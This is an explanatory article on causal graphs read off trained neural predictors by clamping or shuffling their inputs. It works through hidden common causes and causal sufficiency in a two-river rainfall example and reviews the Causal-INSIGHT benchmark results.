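# Causal graphs drawn by intervening on a trained neural predictor, and the assumption of causal sufficiency

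## What an intervention on a predictor's inputs measures

A neural network that forecasts several quantities at once stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and few people could tell from the weights which quantity the network uses to forecast which. A researcher can test this more directly by changing one input, keeping the others fixed, running the network again and noting which forecasts change. After repeating this for each input, the researcher can draw a graph with an arrow from each input to every forecast that responded to it.

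A causal graph drawn by intervening on a predictor's inputs describes the predictor. Researchers in neuroscience, climate science, meteorology and cell biology also want it to describe the system they study, such as the brain or the ocean, and that requires further assumptions. The main one is causal sufficiency, which means that no common cause of the measured quantities is missing from the data.

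### One changed value

Take a forecaster for three hourly series: outdoor temperature, electricity demand and electricity price, all in standardised units. Suppose training has settled on the following rule, which is far simpler than any real network:

- next temperature = 0.9 × temperature
- next demand = 0.5 × temperature + 0.4 × demand
- next price = 0.6 × demand + 0.3 × price

Raising the latest temperature reading by one unit, while leaving demand and price as recorded, increases the temperature forecast by 0.9 and the demand forecast by 0.5 but does not change the price forecast. Repeating the test on the other two inputs completes a table of each input's effect on each forecast.

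| Input raised by 1 | Change in temperature forecast | Change in demand forecast | Change in price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Demand | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Price | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The rule is the *predictor*, a fixed, trained model that maps measured variables to forecasts of those or other variables. An *input intervention* sets, shifts or shuffles one of the predictor's inputs and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry in the table is a response score, which is the absolute change in the forecast, |f(x′) − f(x)|. Here f is the predictor, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one. Drawing an arrow for every non-zero entry gives the graph temperature → demand → price, plus a loop from each series to itself.

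In *Causal-INSIGHT*, Redden, Wang and Li (2026) train a network to predict each series from its own past and from the past and present of the others, and then freeze it. They overwrite one series at the first time step, usually with the largest value in that series, and leave everything else as recorded. The score for series i acting on series j at time t is the absolute difference between the network's predictions of j with and without this change. For each pair, they keep the largest score over time and use the time when it occurs as the estimated delay. Real networks rarely give scores of exactly zero, so the method needs a cutoff for drawing arrows. They rank the pairs by score and draw arrows for the top m. To choose m, they test how well the frozen network predicts when it receives only the inputs that have arrows, and apply a penalty for each arrow.

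They also keep at most one direction for each pair of different series, the stronger one. If demand moves price and price moves demand in a predictor, the graph would show only one arrow between them. Some of the graph's features therefore come from the rules used to summarise the table.

A score also depends on the values the inputs hold when one of them is changed. If a predictor multiplies two inputs and both are at zero, raising either one alone does not change the output, and Redden and colleagues acknowledge that clamping one variable at a time can miss such joint effects. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the strict definition as the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs that differ only in the entry being tested. That quantity is zero exactly when the output never depends on that entry. A probe tries finitely many changes, so it can find only a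 lower bound. A positive score therefore proves that the predictor depends on the input, but the predictor may also depend on an input that scored zero for the changes tried.

### The model graph and the world graph

In the *model graph*, an arrow from A to B means that changing input A changes the predictor's output for B. In the *world graph*, which has the same variables, the same arrow means that physically changing A would change B if the other measured variables were held fixed. An arrow in the model graph with no matching arrow in the world graph is a *spurious edge*.

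Researchers who know the world graph, for instance because they wrote the simulator that produced the data, can grade the model graph against it. They usually use the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the share of reported edges that are true and the share of true edges that the method reported. If a method reports 10 edges, 8 of them true, and the world graph has 16 edges, the two shares are 0.8 and 0.5 and the F1 score is about 0.62.

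Experimenters can intervene directly on the model graph, which they usually cannot do on the world graph. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can enter a temperature that no thermometer showed. Season and cloud cover affect the outdoor temperature, but during the experiment only the experimenter determines the number entered. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the inputs of a fixed predictor as causes without parents and its output as the effect, and it states that this does not model real-world mechanisms. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the only causal knowledge the experimenter needs is that the inputs cause the output, which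 is true of any program.

Judea Pearl's *do-operator* formally distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The expression E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X equals x. The expression E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when X is set to x, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

Janzing and colleagues give the example of a predictor that has two yes/no inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and both are 1 in half the records. Among the records where x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1, so the average output is 1, which makes x₂ look important. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as it usually does, the average output is ½, the same as with no intervention, which shows that the predictor ignores x₂.

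An input's effect on a model's output does not automatically carry over to the world outside the computer. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ice cream and drownings. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure raises its prediction. This is a real effect of do(input) on the model's output, but selling more ice cream, which is do(variable) in the world, does not cause drownings.

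In the example with two matching inputs, setting inputs by hand also means feeding the predictor a pair such as (0, 1), which never occurred in training, so its response is partly accidental. Raskutti and colleagues describe an outcome that equals each of two identical inputs. One predictor might return the second input, and another the average of the two. The predictors agree on every record that could occur, yet the first has one arrow in its model graph and the second has two. Training can tell the effects of the two inputs apart only if the data contain *independent variation*, meaning that the inputs sometimes change separately.

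### Missing common causes

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a notion of cause based on forecasting. A *Granger-causes* B if A's past improves the forecast of B beyond what the pasts of the other measured series give. An upstream river gauge Granger-causes a downstream one because high water upstream predicts high water downstream. In *Graph Topological Aspects of Granger Causal Network Learning*, Kinnear and Mazumdar (2019) compare the mean squared error of the best linear forecast of B from the pasts of all measured series with that of the best linear forecast that leaves out A's past. If the first error is strictly smaller, A Granger-causes B *with respect to* that collection of series.

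The qualification matters because adding a third gauge between the two may stop the upstream one from improving the forecast, and removing a series can have the opposite effect. For example, rain in the mountains might swell one river within an hour and a separate river within three. Without a rainfall record, the first river's gauge will help forecast the second river, even though no water passes between them and a dam on the first would not affect the second. Rainfall is here a *hidden common cause*, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones, which much of the literature calls a latent confounder. Kinnear and Mazumdar require that a confounder reach each of the two variables by a path that does not pass through the other, so rain that reached the second river only through the first would not qualify.

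*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that every common cause of two or more measured variables is itself measured. El Bouchattaoui (2025), in *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales*, illustrates it with the graph X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ → X₄ → X₅. The set {X₁, X₂, X₄} is not causally sufficient, because X₃ drives both X₂ and X₄ and is missing. Add X₃ and the set becomes sufficient, even though X₅ is still absent. A data set may leave out any number of influences as long as each one touches only a single measured variable; those count as noise. (The phrase has an unrelated use, which appears in the title by Chen and colleagues: there a region of inputs is "sufficient" if placing the input inside it is enough to produce a certain output.)

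A common cause is much less of a problem once it is measured. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a variable Z drives both X and an outcome Y, while X has no effect on Y. X and Y are correlated, but a predictor that receives both Z and X relies little on X, and X gets a low score on a standard importance measure. Without Z, X would become a useful proxy for it, and the predictor's graph could include an arrow from X to Y that is missing from the world graph. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to prove this. The two graphs coincide under a short list of conditions, including causal sufficiency.

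### Letting a change spread

An input intervention changes one input value and holds the others fixed. But when a person's income rises, other entries on their loan application usually change too, and an experimenter may want the intervention to reflect that. Changing those entries as well alters the measured effect, even when the predictor stays the same.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, work through an example in which a bank's network rates applicants' risk of default. The network takes five yes/no entries: high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. They also specify that income affects expenses, that both affect cashflow, and that cashflow and the guarantor affect unsecured exposure. One applicant has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but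 neither a high income nor a negative cashflow. The network rates this person high risk.

They use Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition, under which a cause of the rating is a minimal set of entries whose change flips it. The experimenter may hold some of the other entries at their actual values during the test. With the dependence among entries in place, the two causes are income alone and, when cashflow is held at its actual value, expenses together with unsecured exposure.

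Changing income alone flips this applicant's rating because the assumed equations also change expenses. When income becomes high, expenses switch from high to not high, and the two changes together lower the rating. If the experimenter holds expenses at high, changing income no longer flips the rating. If the five entries are treated as independent, the same definition gives three causes, each of them a pair: income and expenses, income and exposure, and expenses and exposure.

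The difference persists in a larger case, a network that Strobel and colleagues trained on records from the US food-aid programme SNAP to flag households for benefit-error reviews. When they ignored the dependence among inputs, the median number of causes per flagged household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious, meaning that they failed the definition of a cause under the dependence graph they drew up from the programme's regulations. If that graph were wrong, the count would be wrong too. Passing a change on to other inputs therefore requires assuming, before the experiment starts, how those inputs depend on one another in the world.

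Changing one input alone avoids those assumptions, but *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that such queries routinely evaluate the predictor on combinations of features that never arise in practice. Changing one input alone also misses indirect effects. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) notes that an input may have no effect on a prediction even though the real-world quantity it represents does, through other variables that the model also receives.

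In a time series, a change can also spread through later predictions. The *one-step response* is the change in the next prediction after an input intervention. A *rollout* feeds predictions back in as inputs, so the change can spread over many steps. In the electricity example, one extra unit of temperature doesn't change the next price forecast. In a rollout, however, it raises the price forecast for the second hour by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, because forecast demand has risen in the meantime, and the forecast for the third hour by 0.48. A graph drawn from the rollout therefore has an arrow from temperature to price that is missing from a graph drawn from one-step responses.

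For linear predictors, total influence can be computed from the one-step coefficients by matrix algebra. Kinnear and Mazumdar collect these coefficients in a matrix B, whose entry for a pair of series is zero at every lag exactly when there is no Granger causality between them. The square of B holds the effects along paths of two arrows, the cube holds those along paths of three, and the sum of all the powers gives the total influence. Effects along different paths can cancel in this sum. In one of their examples, a first series raises a second and lowers a third by the same amount, and a fourth adds the two together, so the first has no net effect on the fourth even though every link is real.

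One-step responses measure direct influence and rollouts measure total influence, but only roughly, because which influences count as direct depends on the time between readings. If the utility had kept readings only for every second hour, the best one-step rule would predict price directly from temperature with a coefficient of 0.30, and demand would no longer appear as an intermediate step. The one-step response corresponds most naturally to the world graph, which holds the other measured variables fixed. Someone planning an actual intervention may care more about total influence. El Bouchattaoui describes a rollout method for medical treatment that fits one-step models to patient records, replaces the future treatments with a new plan, and runs the simulation forward many times to obtain an average outcome. Whether the result holds for actual patients depends on assumptions about confounding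 that the simulation cannot test.

### Two readings of the same graph

On one reading, the graph explains the predictor. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that a rejected loan applicant needs this kind of explanation, because the bank's model determines whether the applicant gets the loan. They used data from a peer-to-peer lender to train a model that predicts default, then ranked each applicant's features in two ways, by setting inputs and by conditioning on observed values. For each ranking, they moved the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking based on setting inputs.

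On the other reading, the graph is evidence about the world. The same paper tests this case with gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, computed as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The predictor was a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a group that vary together and drop the rest. The ranking based on observed values recovered more of the 40 true genes than the ranking based on interventions, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. The intervention-based ranking was therefore less informative about the biology, although it described the predictor more faithfully. Hidden causes did not produce this difference, since the simulated response depended only on measured genes and noise.

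In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospitals in the data had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. An arrow from asthma to lower predicted risk correctly describes the model, and anyone auditing the model would want to know about it, but it would be dangerous to treat that arrow as a reason to send asthma patients home.

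Redden and colleagues offer both readings of their graphs. They call the graphs "model-implied" throughout, but add that under the standard assumptions of Granger-style analysis, the arrows correspond to causal influence in the process that generated the data. They list causal sufficiency among their assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, says that the assumptions needed for a causal reading are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. Buijsman takes a middle position, treating a graph extracted from a predictor as a candidate explanation of the phenomenon that is likely to contain errors and worth testing by intervening in the world.

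## A hidden common cause worked out in numbers

The example of two separate rivers fed by the same rain is simple enough to work out by hand. Let Z(t) be the rainfall in hour t, expressed as a deviation from its average. It is random, with variance 1, and independent from one hour to the next. The first river responds after one hour and the second after two:

- X(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)
- Y(t) = Z(t−2) + u(t)

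X and Y are the readings of the two river gauges, and e and u are independent noise terms, each with variance 0.25. All the randomness is Gaussian (bell-curve). No water passes between the rivers, so the world graph has no arrow between X and Y. The data set includes both gauge readings but not rainfall, their common cause, so causal sufficiency fails.

### The forecast and the intervention

A predictor of Y(t) may use every earlier reading of both gauges, but only one of them helps. Y(t) contains the rain of hour t−2, and so does X(t−1), which equals Z(t−2) + e(t−1). All the other earlier readings contain rain from different hours. With Gaussian variables, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is linear, and its weight is a covariance divided by a variance:

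weight = Cov(Y(t), X(t−1)) / Var(X(t−1)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The best predictor of Y(t) is therefore 0.8 X(t−1). The weight is below 1 because a high reading on the first gauge is, on average, four-fifths rain and one-fifth noise. A flexible enough neural network, trained on enough of these records to minimise squared error, will approach the same rule. Earlier readings don't help predict X, because none of them contains the rain that is about to reach the first river, so the model graph has a single arrow, from X to Y.

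Raising the input X(t−1) by 1 raises the forecast of Y(t) by 0.8. Physically raising the first river by 1, for example by releasing water from a dam, leaves the second river unchanged, because X does not appear in the equation for Y. In Pearl's notation, E[Y(t) | X(t−1) = x] is 0.8x, while E[Y(t) | do(X(t−1) = x)] is 0 for every x. The forecast is still sound, because anyone who reads 1 on the first gauge should expect 0.8 on the second unless they know that water was released from the dam.

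Shuffling X leads to the same spurious edge. With X intact, the forecast error is Y(t) − 0.8 X(t−1) = 0.2 Z(t−2) + u(t) − 0.8 e(t−1), and its variance is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.45. Shuffling the X readings across time makes the input unrelated to Y and raises the error variance to 1.25 + 0.8² × 1.25 = 2.05. A Granger test would instead compare 0.45 with the error variance of a forecaster fitted without X, which equals the variance of Y, 1.25. Shuffling gives the bigger rise because the fixed predictor still applies its weight of 0.8 to an input that is now noise.

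### More data

With n hours of records, the standard error of the fitted weight is about 0.6/√n, or 0.06 for 100 hours and 0.006 for 10,000. With more data, the estimate converges to 0.8, even though the physical effect is 0.

Collecting data under other conditions may not help either. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that if a hidden cause acts on the measured variables in the same way in every setting, the false dependencies can be as stable as the genuine ones. In the river example, a change in rainfall variance would give some warning. In a dry season with a rainfall variance of 0.5, the weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, whereas a genuine physical effect of X on Y would stay the same. But if the rainfall variance were the same in every season, the weight would stay at 0.8.

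### The same failure in Granger analysis

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou) describes this failure with the same two delays. An unobserved variable affects one series after one step and another after two, so the series that responds first Granger-causes the other. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (Meng, 2020) gives a version with delays of two and four steps. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives a physiological case. In its simplified model, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and there is no link between those two. An analyst who records only heart rate and blood pressure may still find one.

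According to *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015), Granger himself warned of spurious results when a model leaves out relevant variables. The paper examines a safeguard, which is to repeat the test on the recording played backwards and check whether the direction of influence flips, as it should if the influence is real. This works against some kinds of noise, but it can't rule out a hidden common cause. In the river example, when the recording is played backwards, the second gauge leads the first and predicts it with a weight of 0.8, so the direction flips just as it would if X really drove Y.

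A neural network needs the same assumption as the linear model it replaces. Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020) state in *Amortized Causal Discovery* that the edges found by nonlinear Granger causality match the causal graph if the data include all relevant variables and nothing acts instantaneously. In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods for finding causal graphs in time series, four of them based on deep learning, and list none as supporting hidden common causes. They added such causes to simulated data, giving each pair of variables a probability of between 0.1 and 0.9 of sharing one. Accuracy generally fell as this and other violations grew more severe. The deep-learning methods still mostly performed best, so they may well be a sensible choice when hidden causes are likely, but their extra edges warrant as much suspicion as those from other methods.

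### Measuring the rain

Suppose the utility that runs the gauges adds an exact rainfall record. Since Y(t) = Z(t−2) + u(t), the best predictor now puts a weight of 1 on Z(t−2) and 0 on X(t−1), which removes the spurious edge, and its error falls to 0.25.

This holds only if the predictor receives rainfall from two hours back and can represent the way rain acts. If its input window holds only the latest hour, the rainfall record contains no information about Y(t), and X keeps its weight of 0.8. For the second condition, suppose both rivers respond to (Z² − 1)/√2, which also has variance 1, instead of Z. A Gaussian Z is uncorrelated with its own square, so a linear predictor gains nothing from the exact rainfall record and again puts 0.8 on X. A neural network could learn to square the input. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan,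 Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) handles measured common causes of this kind by first predicting every series from them with a flexible model, then looking for links among the residuals. In its simulations, about 5% of the reported edges were false, against 13% for an ordinary linear autoregression.

A real rain gauge also has errors. If it records W(t) = Z(t) + noise, with a noise variance of 0.25, then X(t−1) and W(t−2) are equally good records of the same rain, and the best predictor gives them the same weight, w. The forecast error must be uncorrelated with X(t−1), so 1 − 1.25w − w = 0 and w = 4/9. Including the rain gauge reduces the spurious weight only from 0.80 to 0.44.

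For a rain gauge with noise variance s, the weight on X is 4/(5 + 1/s):

| Noise variance of the rain gauge | Weight on X |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| No rain gauge | 0.80 |

Several mediocre gauges can replace a good one, provided their errors are independent. Ten gauges, each with a noise variance of 0.25, would reduce the weight on X to 4/45, or about 0.09.

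Researchers often rely on such stand-ins. Meng mentions economists who cannot measure a country's financial development and use the ratio of bank deposits to income instead. He warns that treating a stand-in as the confounder itself leaves bias. Anderson (2019) gives general conditions under which adding noise to a set of series creates new Granger causality, and conditions under which it does not.

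Noise also hides true edges. In the river example, the rain's true weight of 1 shrank to 4/9. Elvira simulated a chain of five series, each driving the next with a coefficient of 0.6, and added measurement noise before running a Granger test. At the highest noise level, the coefficients of the true edges shrank to between 0.13 and 0.19, and the test found only 38% of those edges, compared with all of them in clean data. Of the edges it reported, 94% were true. Noise therefore mostly removed edges in that simulation, whereas in the river example it preserves a false one.

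### Rain with a memory

So far each hour's rain has been independent of the last, which is not how weather behaves. Suppose instead that rainfall in successive hours has a correlation of 0.8, with the variance still 1, and that the rain is again unmeasured. Take a predictor that uses only the latest reading from each gauge. Its weights a and b in the forecast of X(t), on X(t−1) and Y(t−1), solve two equations:

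- 1.25a + 0.8b = 0.8
- 0.8a + 1.25b = 0.64

The solution is a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.17, so an arrow from Y to X has appeared, even though Y responds to the rain later than X does. Forecasting the first river depends on how hard it has been raining, which the first gauge measures with noise. The second gauge adds a reading of the hour before, which is informative now that rain persists. If the first gauge were free of noise, the reverse arrow would vanish. Giving the predictor the full history of both gauges only reduces the reverse weight to about 0.09. The one-reading predictor's forward weight, from X to Y, is 0.66.

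Arrows in both directions can therefore be a sign of a hidden common cause. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, recommends suspecting one whenever a Granger test finds influence both ways, and cites simulations by the economist Christopher Sims in which two series driven by a third showed two-way causality more often than one-way. Kinnear and Mazumdar prove a stronger result: if the true graph has no cycles, two series that Granger-cause each other when tested as a pair must have a confounder.

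A two-way arrow doesn't reliably indicate a hidden common cause, though. Two variables may really influence each other, and Maziarz notes that recording a one-way process too rarely can also make it look two-way. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no hidden variable and no randomness. One series drives another, and an exact formula recovers the driver from two successive values of the driven series, so a Granger test would report an arrow from effect to cause. A one-way arrow doesn't rule out a hidden common cause either, because the original rivers, with their memoryless rain, produced one.

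### A true edge that vanishes

A hidden common cause can also conceal a real influence. Go back to memoryless, unmeasured rain and suppose that engineers divert water away from the second river whenever the first runs high, so that each extra unit in X lowers Y by 0.8 an hour later:

Y(t) = Z(t−2) − 0.8 X(t−1) + u(t)

The fitted weight on X is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. High water in the first river still indicates that rain is on its way to the second, but the diversion removes, on average, exactly as much water as that rain adds. Changing the input X therefore no longer changes the forecast, and shuffling X does not increase the forecast error. Yet physically raising the first river by 1 would lower the second by 0.8.

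In general, if the true effect is c, the fitted weight is c + 0.8:

| True effect of X on Y | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| +0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −1.6 | −0.8 |

For any true effect between −0.8 and 0, the arrow exists in both graphs but has the wrong sign in the model. An F1 score ignores signs, so it would count the arrow as correct. The direction of the distortion depends on how the hidden cause affects each river. If rain raised one river and lowered the other, the table would have c − 0.8 instead. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) notes that omitted variables in general push a fitted coefficient up or down, depending on the signs of the omitted pathways. If the inputs included an exact rainfall record, the predictor would recover the true values, 1 for the rain and −0.8 for the first river.

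Many methods exclude such cancellations by assuming *faithfulness*, meaning that independence in the data comes from the shape of the causal graph and not from a coincidence among the strengths of its links. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would need a perfect match. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) reports that for many standard models the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so randomly drawn values would almost never hit them, but it adds that violations may occur in practice, especially with limited data. In the river example, 100 hours of records give a standard error of 0.06, so a test requiring two standard errors will usually miss any true effect between −0.92 and −0.68. With 10,000 hours, the range narrows to between −0.812 and −0.788. Engineers who want to keep the second river level would also aim for cancellation, so random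 draws may be the wrong comparison here.

*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), a testing kit for causal discovery in time series, treats hidden common causes and cancelling paths as separate violations and increases each one in steps. The diversion example combines the two, because the path that cancels the true effect runs through the hidden rain.

### An unmeasured step in between

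Not every missing variable does this kind of damage. Take a single river with three gauges, X upstream, M in the middle and Y downstream. Let X be independent noise with variance 1.25, as before, and let

- M(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + m(t)
- Y(t) = M(t−1) + u(t)

where m and u are independent noise. If nobody records M, substituting the first equation into the second gives Y(t) = 0.8 X(t−2) + m(t−1) + u(t), and the best predictor puts 0.8 on X. The number is the same as for the two rivers, but this time releasing one unit of water upstream really does raise the downstream gauge by 0.8, two hours later. The influence is real and indirect. Causal sufficiency holds, because M is not a common cause of X and Y, and the arrow from X to Y belongs in the world graph for those two variables. Elvira draws the same line in a chain of five variables with the third one hidden: the effect of the second on the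 fourth is real, and the only error is to call it direct.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are on the list. In Yuan and Shou's example, yeast releases acetate, which slows the growth of bacteria. The yeast is an indirect cause of the slower growth if acetate is on the list, and a direct cause otherwise.

Loose wording often blurs the distinction. Butler and colleagues introduce causal sufficiency as the absence of missing causal variables, which seems to rule out an unrecorded M. But their formal definition, like the usual one, concerns only common causes. M would become a common cause if it also fed a fourth gauge, V, on a side channel. Whichever of Y and V responded first could then appear to drive the other.

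Adding the missing variable to the inputs does not show whether it is a common cause or a step on the path between the other two variables. Once the predictor receives M, its weight on X drops to 0, just as it did when the two-river predictor received the rain. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains the difference using an ordinary regression of body weight on height. Omitting a common cause produces a spurious extra slope, so the analyst should control for that variable. If the omitted variable instead lies on the path from height to body weight, the extra slope is part of height's effect, and controlling for the variable would remove it. The regression output does not distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to know something about the mechanism, for example that rain falls on both rivers or that a middle gauge sits downstream of the upper one.

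Cancellation also has a different meaning when all the paths are real. In Kinnear and Mazumdar's example, the effects of a first series on a fourth cancel, so a test on those two series alone finds nothing. That result is correct for anyone planning to intervene on the first series, because the fourth would not move. With the diverted river, the same null result would wrongly suggest that intervening has no effect.

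### A measured cause with a near-duplicate

A predictor sometimes divides the weight between its inputs wrongly even when the common cause is in the data. In the two-river example with no diversion and an exact rainfall record, suppose the first river follows the rain so closely that its noise variance is 0.01 instead of 0.25. The correct weights for forecasting Y are still 1 on the rain and 0 on X, but the two inputs are now nearly identical.

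Most training procedures include some *regularisation*, a pressure towards small weights that limits overfitting. In ridge regression, the simplest form, training minimises the sum of squared errors plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. This favours sharing: weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same forecasts as 1 and 0, but their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Let λ be the penalty constant divided by the number of hours of data. Using the exact variances, so that only the penalty causes any error, the two weights solve

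- (1.01 + λ) b_X + b_Z = 1
- b_X + (1 + λ) b_Z = 1

The solution divides the weight between X and Z in the ratio λ to λ + 0.01. With a penalty constant of 10, the results are:

| Hours of data | λ | Weight on X | Weight on rain | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.251 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.250 |

With 100 hours of data, the predictor puts nearly half its weight on a river that has no effect on Y. Its forecast error is only 2% above the minimum of 0.250, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* describes the limiting case of perfect copies, in which ridge regression gives each of k identical inputs 1/k of the weight that one of them would receive alone.

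Without the penalty, the fitted weight on X would be right on average, but 100 hours of data would still be too little. The standard error would be 5/√n, or 0.5 for n = 100, so a single fit could easily put half the weight on the wrong input, or give it a large negative weight.

More data solves this problem by shrinking the spurious weight, whereas the weight caused by unmeasured rain stays at 0.8 however long the records get. Independent variation also helps. If the first river's noise variance goes back up to 0.25, so that the river follows the rain less closely, the weight on X after 1,000 hours drops from 0.33 to 0.04 under the same penalty. Climate emulators lack this variation when carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rise together in their training data.

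## Clamping and shuffling the inputs of time-series forecasters

The two-river predictor has so few weights that a reader can check its arrows by hand. To find the arrows of a trained neural network, researchers have to disturb its inputs and record how its forecasts change. The arrows they find depend partly on the disturbance they choose. Causal-INSIGHT, by Redden and colleagues, overwrites a single value, which they call *clamping*. *UnCLe*, by Bi, Pan and colleagues (2025), shuffles a whole series. Both groups worked largely with simulated data, where they knew the true graph.

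### Clamping one value

Redden and colleagues overwrite the first value of one series in a frozen network's input, score each arrow by the largest change in the forecast, and read the delay from the time of that change. When the network forecasts series j at time t, a mask hides all later values and series j's own value at time t, which is the value being predicted. The other series' values at time t stay visible. The overwritten value is set to the highest value in the series, except for brain signals, where it is set to zero to represent inactivity. The procedure takes one extra run per series and works for any type of network.

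Every input except the clamped value stays as recorded, so a response three steps after the clamp shows how the forecast depends directly on a value three steps back. They describe the effects of a clamp as propagating over time, but forecasts are not fed back in as inputs, as they would be in a rollout. In the electricity example, clamping temperature would therefore never change the price forecast.

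The size of a response also depends on the value that the clamp replaces. Suppose a linear predictor gives two series the same weight, and both series run from 0 to 1. If one is at 0.2 and the other at 0.9 when they are clamped to 1, they change by 0.8 and 0.1, so the first gets a score eight times as high. The time of the clamp therefore affects the sizes of the scores, even if the series behave in the same way throughout the recording. Redden and colleagues argue that the choice of time hardly matters for such series, but this is right only for the delays. Averaging over clamps at many times would remove most of this effect but require more runs.

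### Choosing the number of arrows

To decide how many of the top-ranked arrows to keep, Redden and colleagues use a score called Qbic, modelled on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for weighing fit against complexity:

Qbic(m) = Σⱼ [n log(MSEⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n)]

Here m is the number of arrows in the graph, n is the number of time points, and kⱼ is the number of arrows into series j. MSEⱼ is the frozen network's mean squared error for series j when every series without an arrow into j is masked. The constant λ, which is 0.4 throughout, sets how heavily the score penalizes arrows. Lower scores are better, and the search stops at the first stable minimum.

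The penalty for an extra arrow is small. With 1,000 time points, an arrow offsets its penalty if it reduces its target's forecast error by 0.28%, and with 200 points it needs a reduction of about 1%. The rule still works fairly well. On simulated brain data, Qbic chose graphs without using the true graph, and they reached on average 91% of the best F1 score available from any cutoff on the same ranking.

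Qbic does not remove spurious edges that come from a hidden common cause, because those edges make the predictor more accurate. In the two-river example, masking the first river raises the error for the second from 0.45 to 1.25. Over 1,000 hours, the edge from the first river to the second improves the first term of Qbic by about 1,022 and adds a penalty of 2.8.

### The benchmarks

Redden and colleagues took their test data from *CausalFormer* (2024), which introduced a transformer network designed for finding causal graphs. The simplest sets are simulations of four small structures:

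- In a fork, one series drives two others.
- In a v-structure, two series drive a third.
- In a mediator, one series acts on another through a third.
- In a diamond, one series drives two others, which both drive a fourth.

With ten simulations of each, there are 40 sets. Another ten come from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with ten variables arranged in a ring:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

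The constant F controls how chaotic the system is. Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours, so the true causal graph contains 40 of the 100 possible arrows.

The last 28 sets imitate functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. They contain 5 to 50 brain regions. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* describes how the simulator generates neural signals, which take about 50 milliseconds to act on one another, and then converts them into slower blood-oxygen signals.

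Redden and colleagues probed four kinds of predictor: a plain multilayer network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and the CausalFormer transformer. These are the average F1 scores, with CausalFormer's own method of extracting a graph in the last column:

| Data | MLP, clamped | CNN, clamped | LSTM, clamped | CausalFormer, clamped | CausalFormer, own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
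| Fork | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| V-structure | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mediator | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Diamond | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Simulated fMRI | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

In every row, the best clamped predictor beat all five of the deep-learning methods that Redden and colleagues compared it with.

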